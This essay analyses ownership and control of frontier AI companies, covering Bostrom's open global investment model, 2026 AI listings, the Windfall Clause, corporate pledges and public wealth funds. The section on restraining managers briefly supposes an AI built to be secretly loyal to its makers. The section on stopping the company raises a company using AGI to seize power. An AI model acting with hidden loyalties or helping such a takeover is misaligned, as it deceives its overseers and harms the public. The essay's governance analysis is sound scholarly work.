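Under American law, a later statute overrides an earlier treaty, so Congress can cancel a treaty's effect at home and leave the other country with no remedy in an American court. Property has stronger protection because the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires due process and just compensation when the government takes it. Foreign shareholders can sue under that amendment, which Congress can't override with an ordinary statute.

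Bostrom's examples of broken treaties include the Treaty of Fort Laramie of 1868, which guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux. The US military seized the land in 1876–77, after gold was discovered there. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million, which they have refused because they want the land back. But the Court based that award on the Fifth Amendment, so the case is also a warning about property law, because the compensation came a century late and in money rather than land.

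A foreign government that lost its shares in an AGI company might be in the same position. The Fifth Amendment lets the United States take a company if it pays compensation, which courts normally set at the market value at the time of the taking. That could be far less than the shares would be worth after an intelligence explosion. No payment would restore the lost votes, so property law protects a shareholder's money better than its say in what the company does.

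Bostrom mentions some exceptions to the protection of property. In 1935 the Supreme Court, by five votes to four, let the government escape its promises to pay bondholders in gold. Many Japanese Americans lost property when the government interned them during the Second World War, and Congress did not grant survivors reparations of $20,000 each until 1988. He takes the rarity of such cases as a sign that American property rights are strong. But both happened in national emergencies, which is when an AGI company would most need protection.

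### A model for the transition

Bostrom intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence. He finds it very hard to imagine good government for a world that humans might share with digital minds of many kinds. He hopes that by then people will see more clearly what they need and have superintelligent advisers to help with reform.

The model has no mechanism for ending the transition. MacAskill's draft treaty at least sets a deadline for permanent arrangements, though a country that had become dominant might ignore it. If AGI Corp became dominant, its owners would have strong reason to oppose a reform that took away their power, and they could defend that power with the property rights that had attracted them to invest.

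### The Gini comparison

Bostrom argues that a project belonging to one country could be more unequal than a company, although many people would expect a government project to be fairer. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything).

The coefficient is calculated from a curve showing the share of the total that the poorest 10%, 20% and so on hold together. If *B* is the area under this curve, the coefficient is 1 − 2*B*. Bostrom imagines an American project in which every American has an equal stake and nobody else has any. The curve stays at zero for 95.8% of humanity, then rises in a straight line to 1. The triangle under it has a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so *B* is 0.021 and the coefficient is 0.958.

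He assumes that ownership under open global investment would resemble today's stock ownership. The Gini coefficient for world wealth is about 0.89. Stocks are probably more concentrated, and he puts them at roughly 0.90 to 0.92, though no standard database measures this precisely. If a fraction *p* of humanity holds equal stakes and everyone else has nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. A coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 therefore corresponds to equal ownership by 8–10% of humanity, about twice the percentage who are American.

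The result depends heavily on the measure. The richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth and probably at least half of its stocks. In the American project, no 1% of humanity could hold more than about a 24% share.

| | American project with equal stakes | Shares owned as stocks are today |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.96 | 0.90–0.92 |
| Held by the top 1% of humanity | 24% | Probably at least half |
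| Held by the poorest half | Nothing | Almost nothing |

Bostrom argues that taxes would widen the advantage of open investment, because governments would spend part of the profits on people who own no shares. He also suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for the poor. But he concedes that the company's taxes would go mainly to its home country, and that the poorest governments have the least money to invest.

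The coefficient is even less suitable for comparing control, although Bostrom applies it to influence as well as money. Suppose that seven founders have 50.1% of the votes, as at Anthropic, and the other votes are distributed like world stock ownership, with a coefficient of 0.91. The coefficient for votes is then 1 − 0.499 × 0.09, or about 0.955, which is slightly lower than the figure for the American project. By this measure, a company in which four founders can win every ordinary shareholder vote is more equal than a democracy of 340 million people.

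### Who owned the leading companies in late 2026

It became much easier for the public to buy shares in AI developers in 2026. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed its shares in June, and Anthropic followed in November. Alphabet and Meta were already publicly traded. OpenAI was still private, though its investors included Japan's SoftBank and MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi investment company.

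Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its offering for small investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). The offer price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion on the shares then outstanding, according to The Tech Portal, so the whole sale was roughly 7% of the company and the small investors' part was at most 1.5%. Technology companies, including Taiwan's TSMC, also agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic $1.4 trillion IPO*.

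Foreign states also own part of Anthropic. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, has about 1%, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). The stake was worth about $15 billion at the offer price, according to Chong's *‘IPO and beyond’*. That is around $2,500 for each resident of Singapore. Darasha reports on the news site Zawya that Qatar's fund took part in three funding rounds between September 2025 and May 2026. A state fund can pass gains on to citizens who could never have bought shares themselves, but Singapore and Qatar are small and rich, so their investments do little for people in poor countries.

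Anthropic also doesn't expect to pay a dividend in the foreseeable future, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. For now, shareholders can profit only by selling their shares for more than they paid. Their right to share in profits is worth much less if the people who control the company can postpone payment for as long as they like.

One online commenter on Bostrom's paper objected that the model would reward founders and early investors for making the world more dangerous. The commenter had declined to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation, partly to avoid contributing to that danger. Financial Express lists about 1.7 billion shares belonging to Anthropic's seven founders, worth roughly $165 billion at the close of the first day's trading.

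Bostrom replied that society should not retroactively confiscate money from people who followed the existing rules. Governments could still tax the largest fortunes more heavily, for instance with an extra 10% on income or gains above $1 trillion, but rates close to 100% would be incompatible with the model. This is a fair answer about money, provided the government can still collect taxes from the company's owners, but it doesn't address the founders' votes.

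### Can shareholders restrain the managers?

Many shareholders leave voting to the funds that hold their shares. Bostrom notes that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. He compares this to representative democracy, where citizens also let a few people decide for them. But voters can remove a representative over a particular decision, while people who save through an index fund usually choose it for its low cost and may not know how it votes.

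These funds sometimes act against managers. In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment firm with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, won three seats on the oil company's board with support from all three asset managers. But at Meta, most outside shareholders have backed proposals to give every share one vote, and Zuckerberg has defeated them with his own votes. Founders' special shares, which Bostrom's own illustration includes, therefore prevent his model from spreading control, though it still spreads profits. GIC's 1% of Anthropic gives it only about half a percent of the vote on general matters.

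On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make its AI safe and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. His protection from shareholders could help him keep that promise, since investors who wanted faster profits would find it hard to make him break it. It would also leave investors just as little power over him if they thought he was breaking it.

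Managers could also favour themselves at shareholders' expense. A commenter on Bostrom's paper feared that the builders of a superintelligence might make it put their interests above everyone else's, including the other shareholders'. Bostrom answered that government officials and the heads of charities also misuse their positions, so the objection works only if companies are worse. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't protect investors, who might learn from a company's accounts that a manager had taken money but not that an AI was secretly loyal to him.

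### Would the host country honour foreign stakes in a crisis?

The United States has seized foreign property in wartime. In 1918 the government took over the German company Bayer's American business under the Trading with the Enemy Act and auctioned it to an American firm. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Foreign owners can also face losses in peacetime. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese parent to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, and the Supreme Court upheld the law.

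An investor from Singapore or Canada would probably be safe in most crises, but a Chinese investor would not. This is a serious problem for the ownership model, because the countries most likely to race or to sabotage the project have the least reason to trust its promises. Bostrom's proposed data centres abroad and cryptographic keys would reassure them more than a pledge would, but storing model weights in more countries would make them easier to steal.

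American courts can still restrain the government. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that the Defense Department's supply-chain designation of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The ruling is encouraging for investors, but it protected an American company and did not test whether the government would respect shares held by a rival country during a war scare.

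Another commenter pointed out that China, the second most likely host, has weaker property rights and more political interference in companies. Bostrom replied that a Chinese company would fit his model only if foreign investors had reasonably reliable protection, so these problems make a Chinese version less likely but not less desirable. His answer is consistent, but it makes secure property rights a condition of the model, and foreign investors in China may not have them. Many foreigners who invest in Alibaba, for example, own shares in a Cayman Islands company that controls some of the Chinese business only through contracts.

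### What would stop the company itself?

One reader complained that the paper did not address the possibility of a company using its AGI to try to take over the world. Bostrom answered that the host government could watch AGI companies closely, and that a dangerous project would need the approval of both the company and the government, whereas a state project needs only the government's. He acknowledged that state projects carry similar risks of a power grab and that the comparison is complicated.

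The two approvals are a safeguard when the company and the government disagree, but they fail if a head of government and a chief executive work together. In nonplus's estimate, that is one of the two largest sources of the risk of extreme concentration of power. Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to be too slow during an intelligence explosion, so he suggests regular meetings with senior officials, government representatives inside the company, or even a public-private partnership. These measures would help officials notice a plot by the company's leaders, but they would also bring together the people who would have to cooperate in a joint plot.

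Some of the protections for investors would also make the company harder to stop. Data centres in many countries and a binding promise against nationalisation would make it harder for the company's own government to take it over in an emergency. To protect their investments, foreign shareholders might oppose intervention. The cryptographic keys are more useful for stopping the company, because the countries holding them could shut down the data centres either for that purpose or to prevent the United States from seizing the company. They would have to act before the company built computing capacity that the keys did not control.

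## Company pledges and public stakes

Opening a company to investors everywhere does little for people with no money to invest. They could still gain if the company gave away part of its profits, or if a public body held shares on their behalf. AI companies have made several kinds of pledges to give, and in 2026 American politicians began to discuss public shareholdings.

### The Windfall Clause

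*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profit. It sets a rough threshold for a windfall at annual profits of 1% of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. The paper found no company that had ever earned that much. Companies would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of a windfall, when the promise costs little because each signatory will probably never have to pay.

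The payment works like an income tax with brackets. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these as an illustration:

| Profits as a share of world output | Part of the profits in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company with profits equal to 5% of world output would owe nothing on the first 0.1 percentage points, 1% of the next 0.9 points and 20% of the remaining 4 points. The total is 0.009 + 0.8 = 0.809% of world output, or about 16% of its profits. If world output is $120 trillion, the company would earn $6 trillion and give away about $970 billion, or roughly $118 for each person alive. It would keep about $5 trillion before tax. A company with profits equal to 2% of world output would give away about 10% of them, and one with profits equal to 20% would give away about 34%.

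Because the brackets are percentages of world output, they would still make sense if AI made the whole economy much larger. The small payments due on profits below 1% of world output would let the company and the recipients practise while the sums were modest, and would give a court evidence that the company considered itself bound. In 2018 only Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything. Alphabet would probably owe something today too, since its 2025 profits of about $132 billion after tax were slightly more than 0.1% of world output.

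O'Keefe and colleagues say they are not very confident that companies should adopt the clause, and they present it as a way to start a discussion.

### Can directors legally promise so much?

Many large American companies are registered in Delaware, where directors must act in the company's interests. They may still give to charity if the gift is reasonable, and courts usually defer to their judgement. Delaware courts have used the federal tax code as a rough guide to what is reasonable. The code limits a company's deduction for gifts to 10% of its taxable income. A gift of 16% of $6 trillion looks excessive by that standard.

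O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it. They compare the promise to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company had recently been valued at about $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for the head of a small company, but the options would have sold for far less in 2005.

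They also estimate the cost for an imaginary company that, in 2019, has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. Discounting at 10% a year, they put the present cost of the promise at about $650 million. Their formula multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay. Dividing by 1.1, the usual way to discount at 10%, gives about $1.1 billion. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $447 million that year, so the promise would be generous but comparable to what companies already do.

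The result depends on the windfall being unlikely and far away. If the chance were 20% instead of 1%, the cost would be 20 times as high, and if payments began in five years instead of 41, it would rise by another factor of about 30. A company close to a windfall would therefore find the promise hardest to justify to its shareholders and be least willing to make it. O'Keefe and colleagues already thought in 2020 that time was short. As public benefit corporations, Anthropic and OpenAI do have more legal freedom than an ordinary company to make such a promise.

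### Making the company pay

The clause would be a contract between the company and a distributor, an organisation that receives the money and passes it on. If the company didn't pay, the distributor could sue. American courts have traditionally been willing to enforce promises to charities, especially once the charity has acted on the promise, for example by hiring staff. Shareholders who objected would probably have only about three years from the signing to sue.

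A company might try to evade the clause by moving its profits to a subsidiary, so the contract should count the profits of the whole group. The company could not legally pay everything out to shareholders first, because it must allow for its debts before it pays dividends. It could also sell its AI to a company that hadn't signed, but the price would count as profit, and a sensible seller would demand the AI's full value.

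Ordinary accounting could be a bigger problem. A company that spends all its income on data centres and research reports little profit, even as it becomes the most powerful company in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues want to let signatories reinvest prudently, but they leave the details to later work. They suggest that the payment could depend on the company's market value instead, which managers would find harder to push down without angering shareholders. The company might then owe money in a year when it made none. All these remedies also need a court that the company has to obey.

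### Who would receive the windfall

O'Keefe and colleagues describe several bodies that could distribute the windfall, without choosing between them. A *Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund* would employ experts from many countries to fund whatever improved people's lives most per dollar. Its managers could not approve grants that mainly benefited their own countries, and certain outsiders would have a contractual right to sue them for neglecting the fund's purpose. A *Windfall Trust* would make every living person an equal beneficiary. An *AI for Good Fund* would pay teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals, under a board that might include governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives.

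The experts could probably do more good with the same money, since programmes such as malaria prevention can achieve more per dollar than cash grants. But a person with a legal claim on a trust depends less on the experts' opinion of what they need. The choice matters because whoever runs a body that distributes close to $1 trillion a year would be one of the most powerful people in the world.

Recipients would have no say over the company under any of these plans, and any shares they received would carry no votes. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that all humans might reasonably expect a say in how companies use such powerful AI, but they leave that question aside.

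### Would companies sign?

Signing the clause could win a company goodwill from customers and governments, and help it recruit researchers who want to work for a responsible employer. It might also make it harder to raise money, because investors would expect higher returns from a competitor that hadn't signed. In the top bracket, the clause could discourage useful investment. If the company couldn't deduct the payment from its taxable income, a project that returned 20% a year before tax would be left with 5% after a 25% tax and a 50% payment.

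Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, found a stronger reason to sign. In their model, companies race to build transformative AI, and each chooses a level of safety, with more safety making it slower. The company with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is the chance of avoiding a disaster in which every company loses everything. A company that is only slightly ahead has to cut safety to stay in front.

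How far the leading company cuts safety depends on how much it would hate to lose, measured by *e*. This is 0 if a rival's victory would be as good as the company's own, and 1 if it would be as bad as a disaster. A leader whose capability exceeds its closest rival's by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ is at least *e*. A shared pledge makes losing less bad, because part of the prize goes to the same causes whoever wins. If the companies pledge a fraction *τ* of the prize, and rate giving the whole prize to those causes at *d* on the same scale as *e*, the pledge multiplies *e* by (1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*).

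With a lead of 0.2, *e* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.2, the model gives these results, where a payoff of 1 means winning safely and keeping everything:

| Part of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 16% | 46% | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| About 65% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Both companies gain from each of these pledges. The leader gains most from a pledge of about 65%, the smallest that makes the race fully safe. But the illustrative brackets would take only about 16% from a company earning 5% of world output, and a pledge that small barely changes the danger. For the clause to make a race safer in the way Bova and colleagues describe, its rates would have to be several times as high.

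The model also implies that companies have more to gain from signing when the race is more dangerous. This is encouraging, but it assumes that they recognise the danger. A chief executive who thinks the risk of disaster is exaggerated will see the clause mainly as a cost. The pledge would also take effect only if every competitor signed, so a single refusal would stop it.

In this model, a company so far ahead that it can be fully safe and still win gains nothing from the clause and gives up part of the prize. That company is also the most likely to become a dominant power, so the clause would have to bind it early, while it still thought it might lose.

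### Spreading ownership beforehand

In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning argue that plans of this kind start too late. By the time a company earns 1% of world output, they say, its owners may be strong enough to avoid paying, and everyone else may be too weak to make them. Huang is a researcher at Anthropic, and Manning works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which published the Windfall Clause report.

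They prefer what they call *predistribution*, which means giving people capital and skills before great inequality develops. Their main precedent is the GI Bill of 1944, which helped American veterans get an education, buy homes and start businesses. For AI, they suggest training, cheaper access in poor countries, an allowance of computing power for each citizen, and national funds that own shares in AI companies. Companies that have benefited from publicly funded research might contribute some of the shares.

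*Predistribution over Redistribution* (2024), an earlier essay by the pair, argues that governments would probably break up or nationalise a very large AI company before it owed anything substantial. The US government broke up the Bell telephone system, a much smaller company whose revenue had peaked at about 0.4% of world output in the 1970s. Huang and Manning also write that a company earning 10% of world output would give away only about 1.81% of its profits. This is a mistake, because 1.81% is the payment as a share of world output. The payment is about 18% of profits, which makes the clause considerably more generous than they suggest.

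Their two objections don't fit together well. A government that could still break up such a company could also tax it or make it keep its promise, while one that couldn't might be just as unable to protect shares that citizens had received years earlier. Even so, Huang and Manning seem right to me about the timing. It is easier to get a company to give up shares while it still needs investors, staff and public approval.

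Huang and Manning's case is weaker for skills than for shares, because training would lose most of its economic value if AI could do essentially all useful work. They reply that people who did no work could still own AI and use it for their own purposes.

Widely spread ownership may also become concentrated over time. In October 1992 Russia began giving its citizens about 148 million vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash at once and sold their vouchers cheaply. Within a few years a small number of businessmen controlled much of Russian industry, helped by later sales on favourable terms. A public fund could prevent this by holding the shares itself and paying citizens dividends.

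O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a fund of this type that would also give each member votes that nobody could sell. Of all these ideas, it comes closest to spreading control as well as money. They point out that directors would resist a fund buying up votes, and that Alphabet's share structure would prevent a fund from buying real influence there.

### OpenAI's profit cap and foundation

OpenAI capped its investors' profits in 2019. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The restructuring of October 2025 removed the cap and gave the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, its 26% stake, which OpenAI valued at around $130 billion. The foundation also has a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

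The old limit on investors' returns would have given the nonprofit more than its present 26% stake if returns were very large, which is the case the Windfall Clause is meant for. Suppose, with invented figures, that investors could have received at most $1 trillion in total. The nonprofit would have received nothing until returns reached that amount and everything above it, whereas its present stake gives it 26% of all returns. The limit would have given it more once total returns passed about $1.35 trillion. At $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the limit, compared with $2.6 trillion from its present stake, not counting any extra shares.

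The change therefore means that charity would receive more if OpenAI is moderately successful, but much less if it is enormously successful. In OpenAI's defence, investors might not have paid for the data centres it needed under the old terms, and a 26% stake in a leading company is worth more than all the profits of a failed one. But the case shows that a company can abandon a promise about enormous profits long before it earns them.

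The foundation's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity, and its directors decide what that means in practice. They first committed $25 billion to medical research and protection against the risks of AI. State attorneys general can sue a charity that misuses its money, but ordinary people who hope to benefit normally can't. The foundation also appoints the company's directors, so its board holds both the money and control of the company.

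### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026, a month before its listing, Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% of shares for every 50% the company's value rises above a baseline. Sultan and Shah, in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, reported that Anthropic had not yet disclosed the baseline.

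The rule for additions could mean two things. If each step is 50% of the original baseline, a company worth five times the baseline has risen by 400% and passed eight steps, so the fund would own 5% + 8 × 2% = 21%. If each step is 50% more than the last, the steps come at 1.5, 2.25, about 3.4 and about 5.06 times the baseline. The same company has then passed only three steps, and the fund would own 5% + 3 × 2% = 11%.

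| Company's value compared with the baseline | Fund's share if steps are counted on the baseline | Fund's share if steps compound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9% | 7% |
| 3 | 13% | 9% |
| 5 | 21% | 11% |
| 10 | 41% | 15% |

If the baseline were $1 trillion, the difference at five times that value would be about $500 billion. These figures are also maximums, because the board can refuse every addition. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* notes that the company hasn't said how it will calculate the steps or whether the fund's stake is capped.

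The initial 5% would be worth about $100 billion at Anthropic's valuation when it listed. The company says that this stake and other pledges will together direct roughly 20% of its shares to public purposes. Its founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which is about 8% of the company if they own 10% of it. The remaining 7% or so would come from shares that employees have pledged and Anthropic has matched. Founders and employees can choose causes quite different from the fund's.

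The fund would be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic. According to Business Today, this structure gives it more freedom than a conventional charity, including the freedom to pay particular groups of people directly. Anthropic has already committed $200 million to address AI's effects on jobs, but it says the pace of AI progress may call for "bolder approaches", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’*.

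Anthropic's ownership of the fund is a serious weakness. Moving shares to its own subsidiary doesn't make anyone outside the company richer. Since Anthropic plans no dividends for now, outsiders gain only when the fund sells the shares or gives them away. Anthropic left the fund's governance to a later announcement. Unless the rules give someone else the power to make the fund pay out, the company will judge for itself whether it has kept its promise. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could take on that job, but Anthropic describes the trust as a body for extreme events and long-range issues, so it is poorly suited to supervising regular grants.

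The company has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political contributions. This limit is useful because a fund with $100 billion could buy a lot of influence. But large gifts can create influence without lobbying, because a charity or town that depends on them will be slow to criticise the giver.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, recommended "giving the shares directly to the public", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Dividing $100 billion of stock among everyone in the world would give each person about $12. Direct ownership would also give the public votes, but 5% of the company would carry only about 2.5% of the votes because of the founders' special share.

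### Altman, Sanders and a public wealth fund

A public wealth fund is a publicly owned fund that holds assets for citizens and may pay them dividends. OpenAI proposed one in a policy paper in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Sam Altman had met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a plan to put public stakes in companies such as OpenAI into such a fund. Altman has floated a stake of 5%, while Sanders has proposed 50%. President Trump has also suggested stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, but these would pay citizens nothing if the government simply held them, as it does with its stake in Intel.

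A company can voluntarily give away 5% of its shares, but half is much harder to obtain. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a court might order compensation for a compulsory transfer of shares. If the government had to pay the market price, half of a company worth $1.6 trillion would cost $800 billion, and the public would be no richer until the shares rose. The plan would spread existing wealth only if courts accepted the transfer as a kind of tax.

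Alaska has the best-known fund that pays citizens directly. Its voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund, which has paid a yearly dividend since 1982. Nearly everyone, including children, who has lived in the state for a full calendar year receives the same amount. The dividend was $1,000 in the first year and $1,000 in 2025, but changed greatly in between. The constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend to about half of what the usual formula would have paid, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the cut.

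Norway's fund is far larger, at around $2 trillion for 5.6 million people, and pays no individual dividends. The country taxes oil profits at 78% and invests its oil income abroad. Parliament spends a small part of the fund each year through the ordinary budget, guided by the expected long-run return of about 3%. Norway claimed the seabed in 1963, before anyone found a major oilfield there, which supports Huang and Manning's advice to settle ownership early. But Norway could tax oil heavily because oilfields can't move to another country, whereas an AI company's staff and future data centres are more mobile.

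### What a stake would be worth to each person

Both oil funds are large compared with the number of people who share them. An American AI fund would have to divide its money among about 342 million residents, and a world fund among 8.2 billion people. If the company in question is worth $1.6 trillion, Altman's 5% comes to $80 billion and Sanders's 50% to $800 billion. A fund that pays out 4% of its value a year would give each person the following:

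| | $80 billion | $800 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Value per US resident | $230 | $2,300 |
| Yearly payment per US resident | $9 | $94 |
| Value per person worldwide | $10 | $98 |
| Yearly payment per person worldwide | 40 cents | $4 |

Neither fund would pay enough to replace anyone's wages. To pay each American $10,000 a year at the same rate, a fund would need about $85 trillion, more than 100 times the larger amount here. Stakes in several companies would raise the payments, as would the rapid growth these proposals are meant for. A fund's main value would be the right to larger payments in a much richer future.

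Sharing the payment with the whole world rather than only Americans divides it by about 24, to $4 a person. That is worth far more to someone who lives on $3 a day than to almost any American, but it makes global sharing look pointless to an American voter. None of the American proposals seems likely to include anyone abroad.

### Who decides, and whether control comes with the money

The public could own half of a company's shares without controlling it. Half of Anthropic's ordinary equity would carry about a quarter of the general vote while the founders' special share remained in force. At OpenAI, the foundation would still choose the directors. A law could change these arrangements, but the votes would then go to whoever managed the fund holding the public's shares.

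| Scheme | Who is included | Who decides on payments | Control over the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Potentially everyone in the world | The distributor, within the contract | None |
| OpenAI Foundation | Humanity, according to its mission | The foundation's directors | The foundation appoints the company's directors |
| Anthropic's fund | Charities and groups still to be chosen | Not disclosed when Anthropic announced it | None for the recipients |
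| American public wealth fund | Probably US citizens or residents | Congress, or trustees it appoints | Depends on the votes attached to the shares |
| Alaska's fund | Residents of Alaska | The legislature and governor | Small holdings in many companies |
| Norway's fund | Norwegians, through public spending | Parliament | Votes on small holdings in thousands of foreign companies |

Alaskans and Norwegians can vote out the politicians who make decisions about their money, so they have more power over it than a foundation's beneficiaries do. But none of these arrangements lets the recipients themselves choose what an AI company builds or whose instructions its models follow.

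### A government that regulates its own investment

A government with a large stake in an AI company would lose money whenever its regulators reduced the company's value. Suppose it holds $800 billion of shares and delaying a dangerous model lowers their price by 10%. The delay then costs the public $80 billion on paper, or about $230 for each American. Officials might hesitate to order the delay, and citizens who received dividends might oppose it.

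American experience partly supports this worry. Until 2010 one agency, the Minerals Management Service, both collected royalties from offshore oil and enforced safety on the rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster that year, the government gave these jobs to separate agencies. The General Motors case is less clear. The US Treasury took about 61% of the carmaker in 2009, and the next year safety regulators decided not to investigate a defect in its ignition switches that killed more than 100 people. But they had also declined to investigate in 2007, before the government owned any of the company, so the stake may have made no difference.

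The government already has a financial interest in lenient regulation, because the 21% federal tax on profits gives it a larger claim on an American company's profits than a 5% shareholding would. But the tax applies to every profitable company, while a stake in one gives officials a reason to favour it over its rivals. They could award it contracts, approve its models faster or tolerate a monopoly. They might even help it become dominant to protect the government's investment.

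A public stake also gives a president another way to pressure a company, and this may be the more serious danger. Even shares with restricted votes give officials a reason to call the chief executive. Citizens could each get $94 a year while the president gained influence over the company's AI, which would leave control more concentrated than before.

Several rules could reduce these problems. The fund could hold non-voting shares, or leave the votes to trustees who serve long fixed terms and whom a president couldn't dismiss. A separate agency with no responsibility for the fund's returns could regulate AI. Norway avoids much of the conflict by investing its fund only abroad, but the United States can't do this because most of the companies whose gains it wants to share are American. Equal stakes in all the leading AI companies would remove the reason to favour one of them. But the fund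 would still gain from light rules for the whole industry, so the regulator would need to be independent enough to impose a rule that cost the fund money.

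## Would the gains still be shared once the giver needs nobody?

People often keep expensive promises partly because someone can force them to. A court could order a company to pay what it owed under the Windfall Clause, voters could remove a government that cancelled a dividend, workers could strike, and a rival could win over people the giver had let down. A dominant power might be able to ignore all of them, because machines could do its work and its fighting, and no rival would be strong enough to threaten it. Its payments would then continue only if the people in control still wanted to pay, or if they had earlier bound themselves in a way they couldn't undo.

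### A small gift from an enormous fortune

On the optimistic view, the people in control would need only a little goodwill to share the gains. In Bostrom's example, an owner of 1,000 galaxies who gives away 0.1% provides ten solar systems for every living person. He argues that this would far exceed almost anything people could want for themselves, except to have more than others. He thinks at least one big investor in today's leading AI companies is plausibly this generous. Charities that own part of those companies could make a similar gift, as could a government that taxed the companies and spent a fraction of 1% of its GDP on foreign aid.

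The argument depends on the fortune being astronomical. Suppose the owner controls only the Earth, and output has grown to ten times today's, or about $1,200 trillion a year. Giving away 0.1% of that would provide about $150 a year for each person, and giving everyone $10,000 a year would take nearly 7%. Output would have to reach almost 700 times its present level before 0.1% was enough to provide that income. People might lose their wages long before then, so they would need a much more generous owner at first than later.

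Bostrom also has doubts about the argument, because others may have a claim to the galaxies, and people or governments that give to charity today may behave differently after such a huge change.

Some wants also depend on rank, and no amount of wealth can give everyone the best view in the city or the deciding vote on a council. An owner who enjoys ranking far above everyone else would still have a reason to keep others poor, even if gifts cost him almost nothing.

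A generous owner may not stay generous. If he has a 1% chance each year of cancelling the payments, the chance that they last a century is about 37%. If they were cancelled, people who had come to depend on them would be worse off than if they had kept another way to support themselves.

### One owner or a hundred

The number of owners greatly affects the chance that at least one of them gives enough. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 5% of people would give enough if they owned a fortune this large. With *n* independent owners, that chance is 1 − 0.95^*n*.

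| Owners | Chance of a generous one, if owners are independent | Chance if owners come from the same group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 25 | 72% | 46% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 50% |

Independence is a strong assumption, because the owners might have worked at the same company, read the same books and chosen one another as colleagues. In the right-hand column the average is still 5%, but the owners all come from the same group, which is equally likely to be one where 10% are generous or one where nobody is. The chance that at least one owner is generous then stays below 50%, however many owners there are. Each owner might also leave the giving to somebody else.

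Each owner must also be free to give without the others' permission. If a committee of 25 controlled the whole fortune and decided by majority, at least 13 members would have to be generous. On the same 5% assumption, the chance of that is less than one in a billion if the members are independent of one another. The members who didn't care might let a generous colleague have a tiny part of the fortune, but they would decide whether to.

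Having more owners also raises the chance that one of them is cruel. Herd and cousin_it disagree about whether secure rulers would grow kinder, but suppose 1 person in 100 would use such a fortune to hurt people. With 100 independent owners, the chance of at least one such person is about 63%. A single generous owner could feed everyone even if the other 99 did nothing, but protecting people from a cruel owner would take enough strength to stop him.

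### Why rulers with few supporters provide less

According to selectorate theory, developed by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and several colleagues, rulers have usually shared wealth because they needed support. The theory assumes that rulers want above all to stay in power. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the ruler, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate the ruler needs as supporters. An American president needs tens of millions of voters, while a dictator may need only a few hundred officers and officials. Rulers can reward their supporters with private goods, such as cash, or with public goods, such as clean water, which benefit everyone.

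Suppose a ruler of ten million people has $1 billion, enough to pay for a clean-water project worth $200 to each person. If he needs 1,000 supporters, he can give each of them $1 million instead, and they will prefer the money. If he needs six million, the cash comes to only $167 each, so they will prefer the water. At five million supporters, the two are worth the same to each of them. However many supporters he needs, the project would be worth $2 billion to the country, twice its cost.

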